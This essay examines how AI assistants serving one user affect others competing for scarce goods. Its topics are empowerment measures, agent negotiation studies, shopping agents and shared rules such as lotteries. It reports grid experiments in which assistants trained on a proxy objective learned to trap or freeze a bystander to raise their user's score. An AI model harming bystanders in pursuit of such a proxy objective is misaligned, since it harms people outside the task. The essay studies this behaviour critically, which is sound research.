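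Basu was inclined to judge people's well-being by what they achieve rather than by what they could have achieved. This would avoid the problem, but we could no longer distinguish someone who fasts from someone who starves. Another solution is to list a person's options while assuming that everyone else goes on as they do now. This works well enough for one villager deciding how to get to town, but badly for a government that plans to subsidise cars for the whole village, because the plan will change what the others do.

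### Counting places as well as people

Everyone's option set can grow at once, without anyone losing an option, if the new options are jointly feasible with each other and with the existing ones. In the notation used for the locked room, F must contain every combination of choices from the individual option sets. Learning a song usually meets this condition, and so does giving every labourer a linen shirt.

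Many options are useful even though the people who have them couldn't all use them at once. Suppose a town gives nursery vouchers to 100 families, but its nurseries have only 60 places. If no more than 50 families ever want a place, all 100 have a real option. The town could give out a few more vouchers without hurting anyone.

Suppose that 80 families want a place. Counting the families separately still gives 100 opportunities, but there are only 60 places, so some are counted more than once. The same thing happens if we credit each of the ten candidates with a chance at the same three good jobs, or if we calculate each person's empowerment, a measure of how much one person's actions can influence the future, as if nobody else would interfere, and then add up the results. The count can rise without any improvement in what the group can do. If 20 more families receive vouchers and half of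 them want a place, the count rises to 120, but 90 families compete for the same 60 places. Adding 20 places instead would give all 80 of the original families a place.

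## What happens when an assistant maximizes one user's reachable outcomes

In a town with 60 nursery places for 80 families, an assistant could keep one family's choice open by reserving a place at every nursery until the parents decided. It could do this without knowing which nursery they preferred, if it had been trained to maximize a score for how many outcomes they could still bring about.

The best-known score of this kind is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 for animals and robots. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because they might want to open one later. Anyone who knows how an agent's actions affect its immediate surroundings can calculate its empowerment without knowing its goals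 or the rest of the system.

Measuring only one agent's reachable outcomes makes it easy to overlook the effects on others. Klyubin's examples, which Salge and colleagues repeat, include money in a bank account, sugar around a bacterium and social status in a group of chimpanzees. When one chimpanzee rises in rank, another usually falls, but a researcher can calculate the first animal's gain without considering the second.

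### Options measured in bits

Empowerment is based on mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing by observing another. Let A be a person's action and S′ the state of the world some time later. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is our uncertainty about the later state before we know what the person did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we do. The difference is large if the person's actions largely determine what happens. It also depends on how often the person takes each action, so empowerment is defined as the highest mutual information that any pattern of choices could produce:

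E = max I(A; S′)

If each action has only one possible outcome, no uncertainty remains once we know the action, so H(S′ | A) is zero. H(S′) reaches its maximum of log₂ N when the person is equally likely to bring about each of the N states they can reach. Empowerment is therefore log₂ N when outcomes are certain, so one reachable state gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

When outcomes are uncertain, counting them isn't enough to measure a user's control. Suppose a website offers her two slots for a meeting. If it always books the slot she clicks, she has 1 bit of control. If it books the wrong one a tenth of the time, she has 0.53 bits. If it ignores her click and tosses a coin, she has none, although she may still end up with either slot. If it always books the slot she didn't click, she has 1 bit again, because her click still determines which slot she gets. This makes sense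 if she knows about the reversal, but otherwise she gets the wrong slot every time.

Empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and the outcomes under the policy they actually follow, rather than the maximum over all possible policies. A manager who is equally likely to book any of four slots has an effective empowerment of 2 bits. If she books the ten o'clock slot 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, her effective empowerment is 1.36 bits.

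If she always books ten o'clock, her effective empowerment is zero, the same as if no other slot existed. This measure therefore can't distinguish Sen's person who fasts from the one who starves. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that effective empowerment is zero for anyone who pursues a known goal by a fixed plan, because their choices don't vary. Designers still often use effective empowerment or a rougher substitute, since finding the true maximum can take a lot of computation.

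### Four slots for two meetings

Suppose Sally and Bob share a meeting room with four free one-hour slots tomorrow, and each needs one. Bob usually books first. He can choose any of the four slots, which gives him 2 bits, and Sally can then choose any of the remaining three, which gives her 1.58 bits.

Sally now gets an assistant that can reserve slots before Bob does. It has no information about when she wants to meet, so it acts to maximize her empowerment.

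| Slots reserved for Sally | Slots Sally can choose from | Sally's empowerment | Slots Bob can choose from | Bob's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

Reserving one, two or three of the four slots for Sally doesn't increase her empowerment, because Bob still takes one. Her empowerment rises only if the assistant reserves all four, which leaves Bob none. She then gains 0.42 bits and he loses 2 bits. Three slots go unused because Sally holds only one meeting, and the number of jointly feasible combinations falls from twelve to four.

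The assistant's objective gives no weight to Bob's meeting, so the assistant will give up any number of his options for a small gain in its user's. The objective also gives it no reason to release the three spare slots once she has chosen, unless releasing them would help her.

In the last two rows, Bob has 0 bits whether he has one slot or none, although he can hold his meeting only with one slot. If the designer also counted going without a meeting as an outcome, Bob would have 1 bit with one slot and 0 bits with none. The scores therefore depend on which outcomes the designer lists.

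### A box in the hallway

Yang and colleagues, who gave the example of the manager's meeting rooms, tested such assistants in simulated grids. Each grid contained walls, movable boxes, a user and a bystander. Each person had a square to reach and got a reward for reaching it, whether or not the other person succeeded.

They defined bystander disempowerment as the bystander having less empowerment than they would have under a reference assistant. In their experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

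In one hand-designed layout, boxes trapped the user in a corner near a hallway one person wide. The trained assistant freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which trapped the bystander in the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because the bystander's confinement didn't lower its score.

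Yang and colleagues tried four kinds of assistant, which could harm the bystander in different ways:

- An assistant that could push and pull neighbouring boxes left a box in the hallway.
- An assistant that could only push couldn't undo its mistakes. It helped the user less than the first assistant but harmed the bystander about as much.
- An assistant without a body could move any box from a distance. It could no longer stand in anyone's way, but it could still put a box there.
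- An assistant that could also freeze the bystander for four time steps learned to do so, and did it more often as training went on.

The fourth assistant learned to freeze the bystander without any direct reward for it, only because the user's empowerment was higher when the bystander was frozen. Empowerment was probably higher because a moving bystander can get in the user's way and make the results of the user's actions less predictable. In these hand-designed layouts, the bystander lost empowerment under all four goal-agnostic objectives that Yang and colleagues tested.

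### When helping one person harms another

Yang and colleagues also prove, in plain terms, that a bystander becomes disempowered when the assistant systematically chooses actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. This can happen even when the two people's goals don't conflict, as long as the same actions help one and hinder the other.

A single decision shows how this works. Suppose the assistant has three possible actions, with these effects in bits:

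| Action | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Step aside | +0.8 | 0 |
| Push the box into the hallway | +1.0 | −1.5 |

Let B(a) be an action's effect on the bystander, π(a) the probability that the trained assistant takes it, and π₀(a) the probability that the reference assistant does. The bystander's disempowerment is then

D = Σ (π₀(a) − π(a)) × B(a)

The trained assistant always pushes the box, and the bystander loses 1.5 bits. A random assistant pushes it a third of the time, so the bystander loses 0.5 bits on average. D is therefore 1 bit. The user gains only 0.2 bits more when the assistant pushes the box than when it steps aside, but that is enough to make the trained assistant push.

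Now suppose the assistant also learns to move the box into an empty corner, which gives the user 1.2 bits without harming the bystander. It will do this instead, so a more capable assistant does less harm. But if it then learns to freeze the bystander, and this gives the user 1.3 bits, it will do that and harm the bystander again. More capability adds both harmless and harmful ways to help, and the assistant chooses whichever helps the user most.

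The measured effect on the bystander also depends on the reference. When the assistant pushes the box, the bystander loses 1 bit measured against a random assistant, but 1.5 bits measured against one that waits. Once the trained assistant can use the empty corner, the bystander appears to gain 0.375 bits, although the assistant has done nothing for him. The gain appears only because a random assistant with four actions still blocks the hallway a quarter of the time.

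### How often it happened

Layouts designed by hand can show that a problem is possible, but not how common it is. Yang and colleagues therefore had a program generate 400 layouts on five-by-five grids. They tested assistants with four levels of capability and two objectives, which were to maximize the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal and to help the user reach a goal the assistant knew.

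The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and capability. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a narrower range, 27 to 56 per cent, for assistants that maximize empowerment. If both ranges come from the same version of the research, the highest rates came from the other objective.

These percentages don't measure how often assistants would harm bystanders in a typical home or office. The program always placed the user where boxes could trap them, so the assistant had something to do. It also made sure that the bystander could reach their goal at the start. This makes the results easier to interpret, because any bystander who later couldn't get through had not started out that way. But both rules select for situations where the user needs help and the bystander has something to lose. The percentages also count only how often a loss occurred,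 not how large it was.

The simulated people followed fixed rules and looked for the shortest route to their goals, but they didn't learn from the assistant's actions or find a way to stop it. Real colleagues might complain about the box, which would reduce the harm. They might also get their own assistants, as the two grant applicants did when each bought one in response to the other, and start moving boxes back.

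The experiments also used a rough estimate of empowerment. A person took one deliberate step, then everyone moved at random for two steps, and the simulation recorded where the person ended up. Suppose Sally takes three steps in a long corridor, each to the left or the right. If she chooses all three, she can end up in four different places, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. If she chooses only the first and the other two are random, she has 0.31 bits. The estimate is useful for comparing situations, but it greatly understates what someone with a plan can do.

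A horizon of three steps leaves out anything further away. From the middle of an empty five-by-five grid, a person can reach 21 of the 25 squares within three steps. The corners are four steps away, so if the assistant walls one off, the person's score stays the same. The estimate also counts only where people end up, so it may miss the loss of something a bystander needed to pick up if the bystander can still walk freely.

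### Counting both people

The assistant could instead maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the meeting-room example, this would be enough to protect Bob, because he and Sally have a combined 3.58 bits when no slots are reserved and 2 bits when all four are reserved for Sally.

Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective on 110 variations of a layout with a hallway. When the assistant considered only the user, the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them (96 per cent). The figure is so high because the variations weren't independent. They all had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, with the user trapped, and differed only in the positions of the goal and of a key that people had to pick up first. Since the assistant didn't know anybody's goal, it had little reason to behave differently. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, so the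 assistant couldn't push the box there.

The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. An appendix gives the numbers of layouts as 51 and 55, which would make the first share 48 per cent, so Yang and colleagues may have swapped the two figures. Either way, the joint objective mostly just prevented harm, since where the bystander gained, their empowerment was only about 2 per cent higher than with a random assistant.

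Across the 106 layouts, the user earned significantly less reward when the assistant pursued the joint objective than when it served only the user, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original version of the layout, though, the user still did better with the joint objective than with a random assistant.

Whether the trade is worth it depends on whom the assistant should serve, which the experiment can't settle. Even a joint objective lets the assistant take 1 bit from Bob whenever it gives Sally more than 1 bit. A joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is feasible with one person in a grid but much harder in a busy office.

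### Nine bits of nothing

Empowerment counts all distinguishable outcomes, including those nobody wants, so a higher score need not mean that the user has more useful options, although it has so far. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment therefore has no clear connection to whether people can achieve their goals. They add that an assistant maximizing it would offer people as many options as possible, even if the choice overwhelmed them.

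Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the connection can fail completely. In their example, a person has three steps and might have any of four goals. The assistant can set up the environment in one of two ways. In the first, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step, but can't reach any goal. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of events, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none. That allows 13 possible sequences, or 3.70 bits.

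An assistant that maximizes empowerment would choose the switches. Adding more switches would widen the difference without limit, even if they were useless. Williams's objection about washing powder applies here too, but now an assistant would be acting on the count.

The switches are an extreme case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 starting states each, and ranked the states once by empowerment and once by a score that rises with people's chances of achieving their goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order, so empowerment was a fair guide to attainable goals in these environments. But every outcome in them was a possible goal, which meant no useless switches could inflate empowerment.

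### When a reachable prize loses its value

The bystander in the hallway lost access to a place. With many positional goods, a person can still get the good, but it is less useful because others have it too. Empowerment doesn't measure this loss because it is "a measure of possibility, not actual reward" (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

In the example based on Spence's model, an able worker with a degree earns 200 if only able workers have one, but 150 if everyone does. As long as she can choose whether to study, she has two reachable states, with and without a degree. Her empowerment is therefore 1 bit in both cases, even though her degree earns her 50 less when everyone has one. Similarly, if a company makes all 50 of its managers "directors", each can still hold the title, but it no longer impresses anyone.

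The grant contest shows how badly this could mislead a designer. Suppose Sally and Bob will each spend up to 25 on revisions that cost 1 each, and we treat the number of revisions as the outcome. Each can make from 0 to 25 revisions, which gives 26 outcomes, or 4.70 bits. If an assistant halves the cost, each can make up to 50 revisions, which gives 51 outcomes, or 5.67 bits.

| | Sally's empowerment | Bob's empowerment | Sally's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
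|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an assistant | 4.70 bits | 4.70 bits | 25 | 25 |
| Only Sally has one | 5.67 bits | 4.70 bits | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Both have one | 5.67 bits | 5.67 bits | 25 | 25 |

When only Sally has an assistant, Bob's expected gain falls by more than half, but his empowerment doesn't change. He therefore hasn't been disempowered by Yang and colleagues' definition, if the baseline is the case with no assistant. When both have an assistant, together they gain nearly 2 bits of empowerment, but neither is more likely to win or better off. The joint objective wouldn't help here, because it would count the arms race as progress for both.

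A designer could avoid part of the problem by counting different outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count toward empowerment. If the sensor recorded who won the grant instead of how many drafts each applicant wrote, Sally's assistant would affect Bob's score as well as Sally's.

But the score may barely change when someone's chances fall. Suppose one of the eight equally good runners can either enter the race or stay at home, and the sensor records only whether she wins. A 12.5 per cent chance of winning gives her 0.069 bits. If a coach trains one of her rivals and her chance drops to 10.7 per cent, she has 0.059 bits. Choosing among four colours of running shirt would give her 2 bits if the sensor recorded the colour, about 29 times as much as her original chance of winning.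 An assistant that added up the bits would therefore score higher by offering her more shirt colours than by protecting her chance of winning.

Heitzig and Potham propose a measure based on goals instead. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would achieve it, discounted for delay. They raise each probability to a power greater than one, which favours reliable options, then add the results and take the logarithm. Someone who can achieve any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. But switches that serve no goal add nothing, and a runner whose chance of winning falls loses power if winning is one of the listed goals.

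Their measure partly accounts for rivals, since it averages over the goals other people might have. If there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob wants a bench Sally wants, and a coin toss decides who gets it when both do, her chance of sitting there is 75 per cent. However, the measure treats all listed goals alike, so losing all chance of a good job would count as much as losing all chance of wearing a particular shirt, if both had been equally likely. Heitzig and Potham say they haven't investigated how people can affect one another's power, which is the central question for positional goods.

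How well empowerment captures a bystander's loss therefore depends on the kind of good. When Sally's assistant buys the last plot on the seafront, a fixed-supply good, Bob can no longer reach the state of owning it, and his empowerment score falls. When it helps her get a better degree, a place-value good, he can still get the degree he planned to take, but it will do less for him. When it finds her a smarter suit, a comparative good, he still has his own suit but may look shabby beside her. The boxes and hallways in Yang and colleagues' grids are fixed-supply goods, like the plot, so their percentages leave out the harm that can come from someone else getting a better degree or suit.

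## How an assistant should act when its user's gain is another's loss

Sally's assistant could respond to Bob's losses in three ways, and even a perfect measure of those losses would not show which one it should choose. It could serve her alone and leave Bob to find his own assistant. It could weigh his losses against her gains. Or it could do whatever she asks within rules that apply to them both, and leave fairness to the people who write the rules.

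### Serving the user as a lawyer would

A lawyer betrays her client if she argues less well because she secretly thinks the other side deserves to win. On the partisan view, an assistant owes its user the same loyalty, because other people have their own advocates and the law protects them from fraud, theft and threats.

The law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, already works like this. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes its central rule, that an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the principal, the person the agent serves. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that developers should train AI agents to be loyal in the same way, except where loyalty would mean breaking the law. One of its examples is a shopping assistant that a platform has secretly instructed to favour certain sellers. The user gets what she asked for, within her budget, but never learns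 that another seller charged less or that the assistant was partly working for somebody else.

The risk of divided loyalty is the best argument for the partisan view. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call for agents that act only for their users, so that each side of a deal has its own representative. They expect that, by default, the first successful agents will belong to platform companies, which profit by standing between buyers and sellers. If an assistant may quietly give up some of Sally's interests for the public good, she can't easily check that it isn't doing so to benefit its maker.

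An assistant that takes its user's side can still have limits. Anthropic wants its Claude models to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain for someone, lists five duties, including making no false factual claims on that person's behalf.

Human negotiators often allow themselves to mislead in ways an honest assistant would not. *The Ethics of Negotiation* quotes the view that misleading an opponent about one's true settling point is the essence of negotiation. It also quotes Judge Alvin Rubin, who argued in 1975 that a lawyer may not accept a result that is unconscionably unfair to the other side. An honest assistant can still bargain well. If Sally would pay up to 400,000 for a house, it can keep that private without claiming that her limit is 350,000.

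These limits protect the other party to the deal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that agency law also considers third parties, but these are people who deal with the agent, such as the seller of the house. Bob, who wanted to buy the same house, has no part in the deal, so Sally's honesty towards the seller doesn't protect him. The partisan view depends on Bob also having an advocate about as good as Sally's.

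### When one side has the better agent

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in an office market, with a budget of $100 per employee. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four versions of the market. The agents agreed on 186 sales in the version whose deals the employees carried out. In two of the others, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

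For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. People didn't seem to notice which model they had. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

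If the two price effects add up, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the average price by only 23 cents, so nearly all of the better price comes from having a stronger agent than the other party. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some of those deals may have benefited both sides, while others may have gone to an Opus user instead of a Haiku user.

These were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, using one company's models. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated bargaining. Larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers, but the seller's model affected the outcome much more than the buyer's. If that holds in real markets, a shopper with an excellent assistant may still do badly against a shop that also has one.

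*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies simulated deals between suppliers and their customers. When two models came from the same family, the more capable one took a larger share whichever side it was on, mainly by holding out longer. Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one changed how the value was divided but didn't significantly reduce the total. Differences in patience mattered more (a range of about 40 percentage points) than differences in capability (about 17), so a person who needs money quickly could get a poor price even with a very good agent. Between models from different companies, capability alone didn't determine who did better.

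Equal access also requires more than equal models. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. If Sally runs a hundred copies of an assistant and Bob runs one, they have the same model, but hers can watch a hundred booking pages at once. The paper also raises a more hopeful possibility, that cheap agents could do work that used to require experts, so people who could never afford such help would gain the most.

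*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two remedies, a basic agent for everyone and a system that pairs agents only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Pairing might work for second-hand bikes, which have many buyers and sellers, but it can't help when two people want the same house, because they have to compete with each other.

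Human lawyers are unequal too, and few people conclude that they should stop being loyal. But the evidence undermines the assurance that a loser had an equally good advocate. Losers also may not complain, since many of the people with Haiku didn't know they had done worse.

### Counting what other people lose

The assistant could instead give other people's losses some weight. This approach is most attractive when the harm is pointless, as in the hallway experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the assistant could have helped its user just as much without trapping the bystander.

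Yang and colleagues mention an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment, multiplied by a weight λ, to the user's. They tested equal weights, but even a small λ can prevent a lot of harm. In the meeting-room example, reserving all four slots increased Sally's empowerment by 0.42 bits and reduced Bob's by 2, so any λ above about 0.21 would stop the assistant from doing it. In the invented hallway decision, pushing the box gave the user 0.2 bits more than stepping aside and the bystander 1.5 bits less, so a λ above about 0.13 would stop the assistant from pushing it.

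The main objection is that almost every success in a competition leaves someone else worse off. Suppose Sally and Bob are the only applicants for a job and have equal chances. Sally's assistant helps her write a better letter, which raises her chance to 60 per cent and lowers Bob's to 40. How much Bob has lost depends on the baseline used for comparison.

| Baseline | Bob's chance in that case | Bob's loss |
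|---|---|---|
| Sally doesn't apply | 100% | 60 points |
| Sally applies without help | 50% | 10 points |
| Both apply with equally good help | 50% | 10 points |
| Sally competes honestly under the employer's rules | 40% | None |

If the assistant compared Sally's application with not applying and gave Bob's loss full weight, her gain of 60 points and his loss of 60 would cancel out. Once it also counted her effort, it would advise her not to apply. Bob's assistant, reasoning the same way, would advise him not to apply, and the employer would have no applicants. The random reference assistant in the grid experiments is also an unsuitable comparison, since it might send the employer gibberish in Sally's name.

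John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's disappointment. In his view, the disappointed have no right to protection from such losses unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. This is the last baseline in the table, under which Bob is entitled to an honest contest but not to the job.

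Mill's baseline protects the honest applicant, but it does little about the meeting room, because Sally can reserve all four slots without deceiving or forcing anyone. A modest λ helps there. If λ is one half, for example, the assistant would go ahead when Sally's gain equals Bob's loss, and stop when he loses more than twice what she gains. One half is arbitrary, and whoever chose it would have to defend it. The assistant would also need to count gains to other people, such as Sally's future patients if she is the better surgeon.

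The losses would also have to be measured in a better unit than bits, which don't capture the fall in value of Bob's degree. Even with a better unit, the losses would be hard to estimate, because an assistant usually knows much less about its user's competitors than about its user.

### What one shopper's assistant does to the others

People who buy ordinary goods affect each other mainly through prices, so the losses are especially hard to count. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a shopping platform that has three products of different quality but displays only two. Without AI, shoppers compare the two on display and focus too much on price. An AI agent gives them access to all three and picks the one that is the best value for them. Each seller anticipates how shoppers will choose and sets one price for everyone.

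To put numbers into Guo and colleagues' formulas, suppose that the products have qualities of 3, 2 and 1, and that shoppers value a unit of quality at anything from 0 to 100. Suppose also that without AI, shoppers count quality at half its worth, which is the strongest distortion in the model.

| | No AI, best and middle products displayed | No AI, best and cheapest displayed | Every shopper has an agent |
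|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the best product | 30 | 54.5 | 57.7 |
| Price of the middle product | 10 | Not displayed | 15.4 |
| Price of the cheapest product | Not displayed | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Average shopper's net gain | 120 | 95 | 102 |

Agents leave the average shopper worse off on the platform that displayed the best and middle products. Shoppers had focused too much on price, which forced the two sellers to compete hard. Agents give quality its full value, so the sellers can charge more. On the platform that displayed the best and cheapest products, agents leave the average shopper better off, partly because they can now buy the middle product, which the platform had not displayed.

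Every shopper in the model has an agent, so it doesn't directly show how one person's agent affects others. But a single shopper in a large market hardly affects prices, so other people wouldn't notice if only Sally had an agent. If nearly everyone had one, a shopper without an agent would face roughly the prices in the last column. On the first platform, someone who kept buying the best product would pay 57.7 instead of 30. On the second, someone who kept buying the cheapest would pay 3.8 instead of 9.1. Sally's agent couldn't tell from her own purchase which of these effects the software was having on other shoppers.

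Even the person using the AI can lose. Guo and colleagues also model an assistant that recommends two products and leaves the choice to the shopper. Some shoppers end up worse off than they would without the assistant, even though the best product for them is on the list and has become cheaper. Seeing the other product draws their attention to the price difference, and they switch to a worse product.

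Shoppers can also affect each other through information. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace where each shopper checks whether a firm meets her needs, such as whether a caterer can handle a guest's allergy, and the marketplace shares the results with later shoppers. When AI makes the checks easier, shoppers are less likely to abandon a good firm after a run of bad luck, which benefits those who arrive later.

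More thorough checks can do harm if the marketplace records only that a caterer failed, not why. Lucier and colleagues simulated 15 firms and 5,000 shoppers who made the most thorough checks. An average of 13.3 firms survived when the marketplace kept detailed records, and 6.7 when it recorded only the overall result. But any number of shoppers can use the same firm in this model, so the benefit of detailed records may not extend to a caterer with only one free Saturday.

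It would therefore be unreasonable to expect one assistant to predict and count its effects on prices. Marketplace operators and regulators are better placed to do so because they can observe many purchases.

### Leaving the matter to shared rules

The grant contest provides the best argument for shared rules. When Bob has an AI assistant, Sally can expect 25 with her own assistant and 11.1 without one, before paying for the assistant. If her assistant holds back out of concern for waste, she bears most of the loss. A rule that limits both applicants removes this problem, and neither assistant needs to judge what the other person deserves.

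Lotteries have some experimental support. In *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (2021), Rustamdjan Hakimov, C.-Philipp Heller and colleagues studied free appointments, such as visa interviews, that scalpers book and then sell. When slots go to whoever clicks first, a scalper can book one under a false name, find a buyer, cancel, and immediately rebook it in the buyer's name. Hakimov and colleagues proposed collecting requests over a period and then allocating slots by lottery. A cancelled slot goes into the next lottery, so the scalper can't pass it to a customer. In their laboratory experiments, scalpers made money when slots were first come, first served, and weren't active when slots were allocated by lottery. Speed gives an assistant no advantage in such a lottery, though real scalpers may find tricks that the laboratory participants didn't.

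Bans on ticket bots have worked less well. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, which the US Congress passed in 2016, makes it illegal to get around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission did not bring its first cases until January 2021. Three ticket brokers agreed to penalties of $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million, because they couldn't afford the rest. In 2025 the commission sued another broker, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to evade a limit of six tickets per customer and buy 273 tickets for a single Taylor Swift concert.

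New York has a similar law for restaurants, which took effect in February 2025. It bars outside services from listing or selling reservations without the restaurant's written agreement. This makes it harder to profit from hoarded tables, but it doesn't stop a diner's own assistant from booking ten tables and canceling nine.

Institutions can limit how many applications each person submits. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, restricted each lead researcher to six applications a year after finding that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Such a limit saves reviewers' time and stops one person from crowding out the rest, but applicants can still revise each application as many times as they like.

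Frank's consumption tax addresses overspending on comparative goods, not hoarding. Each household would pay tax on its income minus its savings and an allowance, at rates that rise with spending. In the invented town, a tax of 4 points on the fourth room would turn each household's gain of 2 into a loss of 2. Nobody would build the room or pay the tax, so every household would keep 25 points instead of 23.

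If the tax reduced every bid by the same proportion, the same households would live by the park, but part of the rent would go to the public instead of the landlord. There is also little evidence of how such a tax affects competition for status. India and Sri Lanka taxed household spending for a few years from the late 1950s, but their experience hardly helps answer that question, and they dropped the tax after it raised little money.

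Shared rules can't replace an assistant's own restraint, especially where no rule exists yet. Rules take years to write and enforce, and an assistant can find a loophole in an afternoon. People who already have a good, like the first 20 households in the suburb, may also write the rules to keep others out.

### Five requests

A sensible default is for an assistant to work for its user, honestly and within the rules, and to refuse when others would lose far more than the user would gain. It should rely on shared rules to limit arms races, because holding back alone mostly hurts its own user. No study has shown that this approach works best. It follows from the strengths and weaknesses of the three positions. The requests below show how it would apply, and the last column of the table separates evidence from argument.

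| Request | Help that enlarges what is available | Help that only changes who gets it | Help that destroys others' options | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Teaching useful skills | Teaching exam tricks | None, if the tutoring is honest | Studies of schooling and pay |
| A job application | Describing real skills clearly | Polishing a letter to beat similar rivals | Sending hundreds of applications that bury other people's | Hiring studies for the effects, argument for the advice |
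| Reserving every restaurant table | Finding a free table she had overlooked | Booking the last table she will use | Holding tables she won't use | Argument |
| Bidding for a house | Finding a way to add a second home to the plot | Outbidding another buyer | Tricking a rival into missing the deadline | Argument |
| Damaging a rival's reputation | Giving customers true and useful warnings | Drawing attention to faults that don't matter | Spreading false claims | Argument |

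Tutoring is the easiest request to accept, since the Norwegian estimates suggest that most of its benefit doesn't come at other students' expense. A partisan tutor would teach whatever raises the student's marks, including exam tricks. An assistant that gave some weight to other students' interests would still teach the tricks if the student asked, but would spend more of the lesson on the subject. Better exams would do more good than either approach, because they would make the tricks useless for everyone.

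Honest help with a job application is also acceptable, even though another applicant may not get the job as a result. The spelling experiment suggests that clearer writing needn't mislead employers, so an assistant should help Sally explain what she can do, but should not invent experience for her. If she asks it to apply for 500 jobs, it should suggest the 20 that suit her best, partly for other people's sake, since employers can consider only so many applications. But if every rival sends 500, she may miss out on an interview by sending only 20, and only a limit for everyone would solve the problem.

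Suppose Sally wants to keep her options open on Saturday, so she asks her assistant to book a table at each of eight restaurants and plans to cancel seven an hour before dinner. Having the choice is worth 10 to her. Her bookings initially leave seven other parties without a table. Four of them take tables she cancels, but the other three have already made different plans. Those three lose 30 each, or 90 in total, and three tables stay empty. A purely partisan assistant might agree to this wherever it was legal. An assistant that gave others' losses a weight λ above about 0.11 would refuse. It could instead book her favourite restaurant and keep a list of others that usually have room. Restaurants can also charge a deposit, which gives even a partisan assistant a reason not to book the extra tables.

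Outbidding another buyer for a house takes an option from them but destroys nothing. Suppose Bob would pay up to 390,000 and Sally outbids him at 395,000. She gets the house he would have had, and the seller receives at least 5,000 more than Bob would have paid. Sally's assistant should help her bid and may keep her limit secret, but it should not falsely tell the seller that Bob's loan has fallen through. If the assistant finds that the plot has room for a second home and the council allows one, there may be a home for both of them. It can also tell Sally about other houses she would like just as well, which might leave this one to Bob without making her worse off.

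When Sally asks for help damaging Bob's reputation, the assistant needs to know whether her claims are true. Suppose they both repair websites, and she asks for twenty bad reviews from invented customers. Bob loses work he would have done well, customers may hire someone worse, and readers have less reason to trust honest reviews. All three positions rule this out, and a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews in the United States since October 2024. But if Bob's last three repairs left his customers' sites open to hackers, an accurate warning helps the next customer choose. Bob may lose as much work as he would from the false reviews, but he was never entitled to work he got only because customers didn't know about his mistakes.
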